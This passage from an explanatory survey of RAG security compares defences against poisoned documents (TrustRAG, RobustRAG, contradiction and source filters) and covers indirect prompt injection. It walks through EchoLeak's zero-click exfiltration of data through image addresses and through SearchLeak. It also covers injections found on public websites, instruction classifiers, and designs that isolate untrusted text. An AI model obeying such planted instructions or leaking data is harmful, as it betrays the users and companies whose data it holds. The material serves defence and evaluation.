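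TRIS takes the opposite approach. It clusters the documents using a different embedding model from the retriever's and keeps only the largest cluster. In the tests by Bin Munir and colleagues, the retriever returned 50 documents and the attacker planted five per question, so the forgeries could not form a majority. In an application that retrieves five documents, three forgeries could form a majority, and the filter might then discard the official policy.

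### Contradictions

The forged page contradicts the official policy, and a filter can look for such conflicts. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) builds a graph with a line between any two retrieved documents that contradict each other. It then looks for the largest set of documents with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set, and passes only those documents to the model. If several sets tie for largest, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

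In the leave example, only the policy and the forgery contradict each other. The guide to filing a request, the page on returning to work and the page on sick leave don't give a figure for parental leave, so they are compatible with either one. The largest sets of compatible documents therefore have four documents each, one set with the policy and the other with the forgery, and the filter keeps the set with whichever of those two pages ranks first. If the forgery ranks first, the filter removes the policy, and the model no longer sees any evidence against 6 weeks.

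The method relies on a document's rank to indicate its reliability. A web search engine may consider a site's reputation, but a retriever that compares embeddings ranks documents only by their similarity to the question, which an attacker can raise. The method also works only if the genuine documents outnumber the forgeries, because five planted pages that agree with one another also form a consistent set. In Kumar and Sahaym's comparison, a contradiction check of this type missed 93.5% of the PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions and flagged 45.8% of the genuine ones. It was also slow, because checking ten documents in pairs takes 45 comparisons.

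Other checks compare the documents with what the model learned in training. In TrustRAG's second stage, the model writes its own answer to the question, groups the documents that agree, discards those that conflict or are irrelevant, and chooses the more reliable source. Together, the two stages reduced the success rate of a single planted passage on Natural Questions from 73% to 9%. But the model answered 70% of these questions correctly without documents, compared with 71% with clean ones. On HotpotQA, where it answered only 38% correctly without documents, the attack still succeeded on 18% of questions. This pattern is consistent with the check depending on the model's own knowledge, though other differences between the collections may contribute. A model has no knowledge of one company's leave policy, and its knowledge of public facts may predate a genuine update.

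TRIS has a similar check that drops a document only if it strongly contradicts the model's own answer and contains no evidence of a legitimate update. Bin Munir and colleagues found that this check added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

### Authors and sources

The most useful difference between the two leave pages may be that the personnel department published one and an unauthorised employee published the other. A filter can use this information to set a different threshold for each source. Kumar and Sahaym derive the threshold from the costs of errors. Suppose that admitting a forged page costs $\rho$ times as much as blocking a genuine one, and that a detector puts the probability of forgery at $p$. The expected cost is then $\rho p$ for admitting the page and $1 - p$ for blocking it, so blocking is at least as cheap when

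$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

If a missed forgery costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the filter blocks any page with a score above 0.09. The record of a source $s$ then changes the odds of forgery by a factor $\kappa_s$, and the threshold becomes

$$\tau_s = \frac{1}{1+\rho\,\kappa_s}$$

A new source starts at $\kappa_s = 1$. A good record can lower this factor to 0.25, which raises the threshold to 0.29. A bad record can raise the factor to 20, which lowers the threshold to 0.005. A page that scores 0.1 would get through if it came from the personnel department, but not from a new author.

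This could help with genuine changes that other filters may mistake for forgeries, such as the rise in parental leave to 18 weeks, because the announcement comes from the right department. However, a source can have a good record without having authority over a subject. An engineer who has published accurate technical pages for years would also have a low $\kappa_s$, and a forged leave page from the engineer's account would benefit from it. The application must also verify who published each document, which is often impossible on the open web.

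There is little evidence on how well source weighting works. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, the source label alone perfectly separated forged from genuine documents, but only because they had assigned the sources themselves, so they do not treat results that rely on the label as evidence that a method can detect forgeries. None of the defences they surveyed keeps a trust score for each source and defines how feedback updates it.

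### Answering from each document separately

Another approach is to keep all the documents and limit how much any one of them can influence the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a system that does this, called RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question once for each document, seeing only that document, and the application then combines the answers. A forged page can directly change only the answer based on that page.

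This makes it possible to prove that some answers will survive an attack. Suppose the application retrieves five documents, one of them forged, and takes a majority vote on the answer. The attacker may write anything in the forged document, place it at any rank and know exactly how the defence works. The forged document still pushes out only the lowest-ranked genuine one, so the model gives the same answers from the other four as before.

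Let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer among the genuine documents, $v_2$ the number for the runner-up, and $k'$ the number of forgeries. Each forgery can add one vote to the runner-up, but it can't take any from the leader. The leading answer is therefore certain to win if

$$v_1 > v_2 + k'$$

With one forgery, the lead has to be at least two votes. Documents that don't answer the question cast no vote.

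| Answers from the four genuine documents | Lead | Worst result after one forgery | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four give 16 weeks | 4 | 4 to 1 | Yes |
| Three give 16 weeks, an old handbook gives 6 | 2 | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| Two give 16 weeks, an old handbook gives 6, one has no answer | 1 | 2 to 2 | No |
| One gives 16 weeks, three have no answer | 1 | 1 to 1 | No |

The parental-leave example falls in the last row because only the official policy states the entitlement. The method offers no guarantee for a fact that appears on only one authoritative page.

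The condition is harder to meet when several documents are forged. Even if all $k - k'$ genuine documents agree, the guarantee holds only if $k - k' > k'$, so fewer than half of the retrieved documents can be forged. With five retrieved documents, at most two can be forged, and PoisonedRAG plants five.

A simple vote works for multiple-choice questions, but a model can phrase the same free-text answer in many ways. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. If $n$ answers contain information, it keeps the keywords whose count reaches

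$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where the developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the documents.

Suppose all four genuine documents yield the keyword "16 weeks", one of them also yields "paid", and the forgery yields "6 weeks". With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 3$, the threshold for five answers is 2. "16 weeks" always survives because its count is four, and "6 weeks" is always dropped because its count is one. The attacker can decide only whether "paid" survives, since including it in the forgery raises its count from one to two. To certify the answer, the developer has the model write a final answer from each possible set of surviving keywords and takes the worst one. The number of sets doubles with every keyword the attacker controls, so Xiang and colleagues record no guarantee when there are more than about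 15 such keywords.

For longer answers, a second version of RobustRAG chooses one token at a time. The model reads each document separately, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Since no probability exceeds one, a single forged document can raise a token's total by at most one. If the two highest totals are too close, the application uses the token that the model would choose without any documents.

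On RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary RAG application. For 38% of questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would remain correct under any attack within the assumed limit. Many of the other answers might also survive a real attack, but without that guarantee. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. These experiments mostly assumed one malicious passage among ten.

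The certification takes the genuine documents and the correct answer as inputs, so a developer can run it on a test collection. It can't certify the answer to an employee's question when nobody knows which documents are genuine. It also protects whatever answer the genuine documents support, including an outdated figure if most of them are old.

Zhou and colleagues tested RobustRAG with more forgeries. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 27% of questions when one of five passages was planted, 63% when three were, and 83% when all five were. RobustRAG also lowered accuracy on clean documents, from 71% to 61% on Natural Questions and from 71% to 54% on HotpotQA. A model that reads each page alone may find no single page sufficient to answer HotpotQA's multi-page questions. Similarly, a question about whether a first-year employee qualifies for parental leave may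 require both the leave policy and a page on eligibility.

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that real retrievers often return too few documents that can each answer the question alone, and that calling the model separately for each document takes too much computation. In Zhou and colleagues' test, RobustRAG needed 11 calls per question instead of one and took 11 to 12 times as long. The application can make most of these calls in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

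### Clues in the test forgeries

Kumar and Sahaym argue that many published detection results depend on accidental clues in the forged documents. The most important clue comes from the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which copies the target question word for word into each planted passage so that the retriever will select the passage. Genuine documents rarely contain an employee's exact question, so a filter can spot these forgeries even if it can't recognise false information.

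Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used forgeries that contained the target question, and five used forgeries with a different clue, such as an unusual length or repeated text. Two used neither kind, and the remaining six were not described in enough detail to classify. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold they used.

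To measure the effect of this clue, Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from each of the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages for their target questions, so the attack remained viable, though they expect a lower share in a corpus of millions of documents. They then tested RAGuard, a filter that compares the perplexity of a document's two halves and checks for unusual similarity to the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

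For comparison, they built a trivial detector that only checks whether a document contains the question. It caught every original passage and flagged 2.5% of genuine documents, better than RAGuard on both counts. When the question was removed from the passages, the detector missed 88.2% of them.

The next table compares the filters. The false-positive rates and delays are averages across four corpora (general, medical, financial and legal). The miss rates are for Natural Questions only.

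| Filter | False-positive rate | Delay per question | Miss rate, question in the forgery | Miss rate, question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.3% | 503 ms | 100% | 100% |
| RAGuard | 9.8% | 487 ms | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| DRS (looks for unusual embeddings) | 10.3% | 0.4 ms | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage only | 24.4% | 125 ms | 0% | 7.0% |
| RAGDefender (clusters by meaning and shared terms) | 5.7% | 19 ms | 4.5% | 17.2% |
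| Contradiction check based on *ReliabilityRAG* | 42.0% | 7,258 ms | 93.5% | 86.6% |
| Near-duplicate check | 3.9% | 0.4 ms | 67.8% | 98.9% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own trained classifier | 2.1% | 6 ms | 1.5% | 11.8% |

The delays were measured on a desktop processor without a graphics card, and dedicated hardware would shorten some of them. Even false-positive rates much lower than TrustRAG's 24.4% can produce more false alarms than correct ones when forgeries are rare.

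The clustering filters did well even without the question because they detect a different pattern, five similar passages about the same subject. But a filter can achieve a good miss rate by removing every passage. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the released TrustRAG code on the top five passages for each question, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left an empty context for 84 of them. That stops the false answer, but a company assistant with no documents can't give the correct one either. An attacker who wants the assistant to stop answering questions about leave would therefore succeed.

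Document length was another clue, because the forgeries in the medical corpus were shorter than the genuine documents. After Kumar and Sahaym gave both groups a similar range of lengths, the miss rate of TrustRAG's clustering stage rose from 0% to 82.7%, and that of their own classifier rose from 0% to 98.6%. The classifier still ranked most forgeries above most genuine documents, with an AUROC of 0.953, but almost all the forgeries' scores had dropped below the threshold. A new threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both the length difference and the copied question, the AUROC fell to 0.503, about the level of chance, so no threshold could usefully separate the two groups. These changes also weakened the attack, since only 18% of those forgeries still reached the results for their target question.

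An attacker who knows how a filter works can usually defeat it. When Kumar and Sahaym tuned an attack against their own classifier, 97.7% of the attack's documents got through.

Their comparison has limits. They tested only 40 questions per corpus, on corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with one retriever, and they generated most of the forgeries themselves. They also reimplemented the published filters, so some differences may come from their versions, though they got similar results when they ran the original code for TrustRAG and RAGDefender. They tested their main finding, that deleting the copied question disables RAGuard, on the original PoisonedRAG passages but with their own version of the filter.

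### Attacks prevented and false answers introduced

A filter changes the context, so it can also cause wrong answers that the application would not otherwise have given. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured this by running every question on a clean and a poisoned corpus, each with and without the defence. They kept the question, the attacker's answer and the answering model the same across all four conditions. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages and Llama 3 8B as the main model.

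For HotpotQA with one planted passage, the table shows how many of the 100 answers contained the attacker's text.

| Corpus | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| One planted passage | 60 | 60 |

Some answers contain the attacker's text even without an attack, for instance because the model makes the same mistake by itself. TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 attacks, but the attacker's text also appeared in 20 answers that had not contained it before. With $P$ for the share of answers that improved and $J$ for the share that got worse, the net benefit is

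$$N = P - J = 0.20 - 0.20 = 0$$

A report that counted only prevented attacks would show TrustRAG stopping a third of them. Comparing the effect of poisoning with and without the defence can also mislead. Poisoning added 43 bad answers without TrustRAG (60 minus 17) and 31 with it (60 minus 29). The difference of 12 comes entirely from TrustRAG's worse results on the clean corpus.

Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it, and the text search counted this as a successful attack.

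Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, therefore judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. By this measure, TrustRAG reduced the number of successful attacks on HotpotQA from 35 to 11 with one planted passage, and from 77 to 9 with five. A version of RobustRAG reduced it only to 34 with one passage and to 58 with five. Instructing the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number from 35 to 61 with one passage. The judge was uncertain about some answers, including 10 of TrustRAG's with one passage, so answers not counted as successful attacks were not necessarily safe.

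It is also unclear whether TrustRAG's answers remained useful. On a clean corpus, the judge couldn't decide whether its answers to 147 of 200 other HotpotQA questions were correct. Dahal and Xiong adapted both defences to a common test system, so their results may differ from those of the original programs.

A filter's success can depend on how many passages an attacker plants. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for an unusual gap between the retrieval scores of the documents in the context. A single planted passage that closely matches the question scores well above four genuine ones. With one planted passage and a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean contexts, the detector intercepted 59 of 60 bad outputs on HotpotQA. With five, it intercepted none of 96, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46, because all five documents in the context were forgeries with similar scores and there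 was no gap to detect. A clustering filter, by contrast, needs several forgeries and misses a single one.

Removing only some of the planted passages may not stop an attack either. Dahal and Xiong took successful attacks that used five planted passages and kept only one passage at a time. In all 96 attacks on HotpotQA and 91 of 92 on Natural Questions, at least one of the five passages was enough for the attack to succeed without the other four. On HotpotQA, the model saw only that passage, because the five planted passages had displaced every genuine document. An attack can therefore still succeed if a filter removes four of the five planted passages and doesn't replace them with genuine documents.

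They also examined attacks in which no single document contains the false answer. In this "split-knowledge" probe, the model reaches the attacker's answer by combining the planted passage with a genuine one. For example, a planted page might claim that parental leave follows the sick-leave schedule, and the genuine sick-leave page might list 6 weeks. A filter that checks each page for a wrong leave figure would find none.

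Such attacks rarely worked as intended. Of 311 HotpotQA questions, 27 produced the attacker's answer, and in 17 of those the planted passage was enough without the genuine one. Only seven met the strict test, in which the answer appeared with both passages and disappeared when the experimenters removed either one. With a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, no questions met it. TrustRAG stopped six of the seven, but the number of answers containing the attacker's text rose from 27 to 37. That total comes from text matching, so it probably includes some answers that rejected the claim.

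### What a credible filter result must report

A company that wants to compare document filters needs more than an AUROC or a count of prevented attacks. Based on the two October evaluations, a credible result includes:

- How the experimenters made the forgeries, including whether they contain the target question and how their lengths compare with those of genuine documents. Kumar and Sahaym recommend repeating the test without each of these clues, because the one that matters varies between corpora.
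- The miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold the company would actually use. A filter that misses nothing but blocks more than half of the genuine documents is not a usable detector.
- Results for different numbers of forgeries, from a single document to enough to fill the context.
- Answers under all four conditions, with separate counts of attacks prevented, false answers introduced, refusals and correct answers. The questions should include some that the model cannot answer from memory, since a company's documents contain many such facts.
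- A check of whether each answer endorses the false claim or only mentions it, with uncertain cases listed separately and a sample read by people.
- A test against an attacker who knows the filter, which also confirms that the altered forgeries still reach the results and still contain the false claim.
- The added delay and the number of extra model calls per question.

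## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A retrieved document can also mislead an application even if every statement in it is true. Suppose someone with a wiki account edits the genuine parental-leave page. They leave the 16 weeks unchanged and add a sentence telling the assistant to end every answer about leave with a link to an outside form that asks for bank details. If the sentence is in white text on a white background, staff won't notice it, but the model will still receive it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the model's user or developer places instructions in content the model will read.

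Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of these attacks in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, credits them with showing that an attacker could control an application remotely, steal data from it or stop it from working without typing anything into it.

### Why a model can obey a document

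The formula for the answer in the first section listed the developer's instructions $s$, the question $x$ and the documents $z_1, \dots, z_k$ separately. The model itself receives them as one string, with $\oplus$ here standing for joining texts end to end:

$$s \oplus x \oplus z_1 \oplus \dots \oplus z_k$$

The model processes all the tokens in this sequence with the same weights, and nothing in the calculation restricts it to following instructions from $s$ and $x$. Chat models receive special markers that show where the developer's or the user's text begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model treats the text after them differently only because it learned to in training. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) write in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications combine instructions and outside data in one context without a reliable way to preserve the boundary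 between them.

Older software has a similar problem, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name. Programmers can largely prevent this by sending the program's own command and the user's input to the database separately, or by rejecting input that doesn't fit a strict format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that format checks don't work reliably for prompt injection, because ordinary language has no strict format. An instruction can take the form of a request, a policy or a remark about what a good answer would include.

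Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document isn't a solution either, because users sometimes want it to follow those instructions. For example, an employee may ask the assistant to follow the steps in a guide to filing a leave request.

### Why a fact check does not catch it

A check could in principle compare the false claim on the forged leave page from earlier sections with other evidence, but an instruction is neither true nor false. On the edited page, the figure of 16 weeks is correct and agrees with every other document, so a filter that looks for contradictions finds none. A clustering filter finds no group of similar forgeries because the attacker changed only one page. A groundedness check may also pass the answer, since the link to the outside form appears in a retrieved document.

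Conversely, a check for instructions misses false claims. Rai trained a small model to detect injected instructions, then ran it on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG that assert wrong answers but contain no instructions. It labelled 298 safe. Before the training, it had caught 14.3% of the passages, so the training made it worse at detecting false claims. A company worried about both injected instructions and false claims needs a separate check for each.

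### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that they could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's emails and files, by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack as follows:

1. The attacker, who has no account at the company, sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot.
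2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about their work. The retriever includes the attacker's email in the context, together with internal material.
3. Following the instructions in the email, Copilot picks out sensitive details from the context and writes them into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's software displays the answer and automatically tries to load an image from that address. The request carries the details to the attacker's server.

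Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The employee does have to use Copilot in a way that makes it retrieve the email, but this is likely to happen eventually in normal work.

Microsoft's three relevant safeguards all failed: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that restricted which websites the page could load content from. Access permissions didn't help either, because Copilot read only material the employee was allowed to see. Nothing in the answer pointed to the email, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it.

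Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10, according to the vulnerability record reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real company. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production system, but the researchers who discovered the flaw extracted the data themselves.

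### SearchLeak

A year later, the data-security company Varonis disclosed another way to get data out of the same product. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the instruction comes from a link rather than a retrieved document. The attacker sends an employee a link to Copilot's search page on Microsoft's own website, and the page submits text from the link to Copilot as if the employee had typed it. After one click, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox and writes what it finds into the address of an image, and the browser sends that data out when it requests the image. Even one email's subject line can be enough to do damage, because companies often put login codes there. Copilot could also reach the employee's calendar and company files.

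Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) rates SearchLeak as critical but scores it 6.5, well below EchoLeak. SearchLeak's record, unlike EchoLeak's, lists a required user action. Microsoft reports no exploitation and says it has fully fixed the problem on its own servers.

A filter on retrieved documents would have found nothing in the SearchLeak attack, because the attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the question. Although the two attacks entered by different routes, both sent data out through a web address that the employee's software loaded automatically. Blocking that automatic loading would have stopped both attacks, whatever the attackers had written.

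### Injections on live websites

EchoLeak and SearchLeak were demonstrations by researchers, whereas *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes injections that the security company Forcepoint found on public websites. One contained a payment link, an amount of $5,000 and directions for completing the purchase. Others tried to make an AI agent delete files, reveal a secret key or send a donation. The milder ones included a hidden request to recommend the site owner's consulting services and a false copyright notice meant to stop an assistant from answering questions about the page.

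Sewani published the code of these pages but no record of an agent that followed their instructions, so the evidence doesn't establish the article's conclusion that in every case "a real-world action executes". At least one example may not be a serious attack, because the request for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest.

Two larger surveys suggest that many such texts are pranks, experiments or protests by website owners. Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found mostly harmless jokes, attempts to influence AI summaries, promotion of businesses, and text meant to keep AI agents away. It found a few attempts to steal data or destroy files, but little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published. The number of injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between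 November 2025 and February 2026. The search did not cover most social media, which the archive leaves out.

Khodayari and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million. Site operators had put 81% of them on their own sites, while visitors' comments and posts accounted for less than 2%. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. The most common text was an instruction for AI systems to return random numbers. About 1,500 injections were meant to improve the reputation of a product, person or source, and only 13 were meant to obtain confidential information.

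These counts could understate or overstate the risk for a RAG application. The search relied on known phrases, so it missed injections in other languages or unfamiliar wording. But about half of the 15,387 injections were in the technical headers that a web server sends with a page, and software that extracts only the page's text would not pass those headers to a model.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey such texts. They took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs.

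| Format of the page | Runs in which the model obeyed | Runs that failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The last two rows make models look safer than they are, because many of those pages were too long for the model to process. Comparing plain text with the snapshot is more informative, since few runs failed in either format. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to information lost in plain text. A snapshot preserves some information about which parts of a page are visible, while plain text presents a hidden comment the same way as a normal paragraph.

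RAG ingestion software usually reduces pages to plain text, the format in which models obeyed injected instructions most often. The software could instead display each page and keep only the text a person would see. Khodayari and colleagues checked injections placed in ordinary page elements and found that 92% of those still present were invisible to readers. This cleaning step would not remove a visible instruction, such as one in the body of an email.

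Small models followed 8.0% of the plain-text injections, while the larger and commercial models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. These rates are for injections found on the web, many of them crude, and for a task in which the models had no tools. An attacker who writes for one application may succeed much more often. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a laboratory test in which hidden text took over an unprotected email summariser.

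### Classifiers that look for instructions

The most direct defence is a document filter that looks for injected instructions before the text reaches the model. The simplest version searches for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, but people who write about prompt injection use the same phrases. Of the 31,206 matches that Khodayari and colleagues found with their list of phrases, about half were tutorials, documentation, news articles and other harmless text. Google also found many harmless matches, and used a language model and then human reviewers to sort them from the rest.

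A trained classifier can use more of the surrounding text. Rai's detector, a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters, takes the question and the retrieved text together as input. The question can help because the same sentence may be harmless in one setting and hostile in another. For example, a line about deleting earlier output is normal in a disk utility's manual but suspicious in a news article. The detector writes a short explanation and then labels the text safe, suspicious or malicious.

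Rai compared it with four other filters and with the same small model before training. The test set had 659 examples, 311 of them malicious. A separate test used 120 pairs in which the same sentence appeared once in a harmless context and once as an attack. The score was how often a filter labelled both correctly.

| Detector | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Both halves of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
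| Phrase filter | 31.2% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 11.3% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 56.3% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M | 10.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Rai's model before training | 88.4% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Rai's model after training | 0.6% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% of the attacks, but it also flagged more than two thirds of the harmless texts, including ordinary documentation and how-to guides. A company handbook is full of sentences that tell the reader what to do, so a filter like this would block much of it. Llama Guard did badly because Meta built it to recognise unsafe content, and an instruction to add a link to an answer may contain nothing unsafe.

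Rai also tested the detector on only part of the input. Without the retrieved text, it missed every attack, as expected, because the attacks were in that text. Without the question, it missed only 1.3% of attacks, but its false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. In most cases, then, the detector could identify an attack from the retrieved text alone, and the question mainly helped with ambiguous sentences.

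The low error rates in the last row are probably optimistic. One language model generated both the training and test examples, and the same attack templates recur in both. The other detectors had no training on this material. Rai used only English text and did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. The trained model took about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for a single question, longer than the 0.1 seconds Rai aimed for.

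Even if the 2.6% false-positive rate held in practice, it would be high for an application that searches the web. At the frequency Khodayari and colleagues measured, a million pages would include about eight with an injection. A filter with Rai's error rates would probably flag all eight, along with about 26,000 harmless pages. Nobody could review them all. The application could drop flagged pages automatically, but it would lose some useful ones.

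### Marking untrusted text and training models to discount it

A developer can also keep the suspicious text and tell the model how to treat it. The application puts a label before and after each retrieved document, and the developer instructs the model to treat everything between the labels as information only and not to follow commands in it. Reddy and Gujral recommend this for emails from outside a company. The method needs no extra model, and the labels can also show where a document came from, such as the personnel department or an unknown sender.

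However, the labels are part of the text, and two of the ten injections that Sewani collected imitated the kind of tags developers use for their own instructions. An application therefore has to remove anything resembling its labels from incoming documents, and keep its own labels attached when another component shortens a document, rewrites it or stores it in memory. Even then, the defence depends on the model to follow the labels. Rai cites an earlier benchmark of five kinds of attack and ten defences, in which many filters and instruction-based defences offered only limited protection against stronger attacks.

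Model developers try to make the distinction more reliable through training. They rank the sources of instruction, usually with the developer's text first, the user's next and retrieved text last. Then they train the model on examples in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher one. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a page that contains an order to write a poem, the training would reward a summary and penalise a poem. After many such examples, the model becomes less likely to follow orders in documents, including orders it has not seen before.

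Training changes how likely a model is to follow an injection, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore every one. In six of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues, the model followed a malicious instruction, for example by switching to German, even after warning that the page contained it. The commercial models they tested pointed out the injection in 25% of runs and the small models in 5%, but these rates are a poor measure of resistance because a model can also resist an injection without mentioning it.

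Ranking instructions by source also fails when text is given the wrong rank. SearchLeak put the attacker's instruction where the user's question should have been, so a model trained to follow users would be expected to obey it. Some legitimate requests also require a model to act on a document, so the right response depends on what the user wanted as well as where the text came from. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google that developers cannot solve indirect prompt injection once and then stop working on it.

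### Barring untrusted text from triggering actions

The remaining approach assumes that the model will sometimes obey, and limits what can happen when it does. An injected instruction can leak private data only if three conditions hold in the same session. The context must contain text that an attacker could have written, the model must have access to private data, and there must be a way to send data out. If $u$, $d$ and $o$ are each 1 when the corresponding condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, the application is safe from this kind of leak as long as

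$$u \cdot d \cdot o = 0$$

In EchoLeak, all three were 1. The outside email supplied the attacker's text, the employee's files supplied the data, and the automatically loaded image provided a way to send the data out. Ordinary software can enforce this rule without judging the wording of any document. When Copilot answers from internal files, it could leave out emails from outside senders, which would set $u$ to 0. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced such an option, and note that the assistant may then overlook relevant information. An assistant that searches the web could run without access to private files, which would set $d$ to 0.

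Setting $o$ to 0 is often the easiest choice for an assistant that only answers questions. The application can remove every web address from the answer except links to the retrieved documents, and refuse to load outside images. For the parental-leave assistant, this would also block the instruction to send employees to a form that asks for bank details.

Actions such as sending an email or deleting a file need a further rule, because they can do harm even if no private data is involved. Many applications ask the user to confirm each action. This works if the user can see exactly what will happen and doesn't approve requests out of habit.

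A stricter design separates planning from reading. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email their manager the dates in a letter about their leave. One model sees only this request and writes a plan to find the letter, extract the dates and send them to the manager. A second model, which cannot send anything, reads the letter and returns the dates. Ordinary software checks that the result consists of dates, looks up the manager's address in the company directory and sends the message. An instruction in the letter to send the message to someone else has no effect, because the application chose the recipient before any model read the letter.

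The letter could still contain false dates, which the assistant would pass on. The design also can't handle a request to do whatever the letter asks, since nobody can write that plan without reading the letter. And the application must correctly identify which texts are untrusted. If it trusts an internal wiki that two thousand employees can edit, any of them, or an intruder with one of their accounts, could give the assistant orders.

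Restrictions can also have gaps. Both Copilot attacks got past a rule that was supposed to limit where the browser could send requests. After SearchLeak, Varonis advised companies to check whether any approved website will fetch an address that a user supplies, since such a site can pass data on to others. It also advised cleaning an answer as it appears on the screen, because a check run only on the finished answer may come too late.

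### Detection compared with restriction

Attackers can try again, which favours restriction. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of injected emails and the model obeys 5% of those it reads. An email that the retriever picks then succeeds with a probability of 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If each attempt has this same independent chance $p$, the probability that at least one of $n$ emails succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

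With 200 emails, that comes to 63%. In reality, attempts with the same wording would tend to fail together, but an attacker who learns from failures could need far fewer than 200. If the application has no way to send data out, the chance of a leak is zero for any number of emails. A developer can also test a rule that blocks outgoing data more thoroughly than a classifier, because the rule behaves the same way whatever the email contains.

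Restrictions on actions and links do not protect the text of the answer. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues classified as hostile tried to produce nonsense or to promote something, and a model needs no special privileges to do either. If a document contains a hidden instruction to praise one supplier's product, only detection or a model that resists the instruction can keep that praise out of the answer. The company also learns from an alarm that someone has tampered with a document. It may not notice a blocked link unless the application records it.

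The balance depends on what the application can do. Sewani considers an assistant that only summarises pages a low risk, and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments a serious risk. For the second kind, a classifier that misses even 1% of attacks is a weak main defence, because one missed email can trigger an irreversible payment. The parental-leave assistant needs few privileges, so its developer can block outside links and images with little inconvenience to employees. The developer can then use a classifier to protect the wording of the answers, with a threshold that doesn't remove large parts of the handbook.

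## How harmless documents weaken refusals and safety classifiers

Retrieved documents can make an application less safe even if nobody has tampered with them. Suppose an employee asks the company assistant how to fake a doctor's note to get more sick leave. Without documents, the model would probably refuse, because developers train models to refuse to help with fraud. With retrieval, the model also receives the company's sick-leave page, which lists what a valid note must contain. The page is accurate and harmless, but some models refuse less often when their context includes pages like this. The added text can also lead a guardrail to label a harmful question safe.

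### Unsafe answers from safe documents

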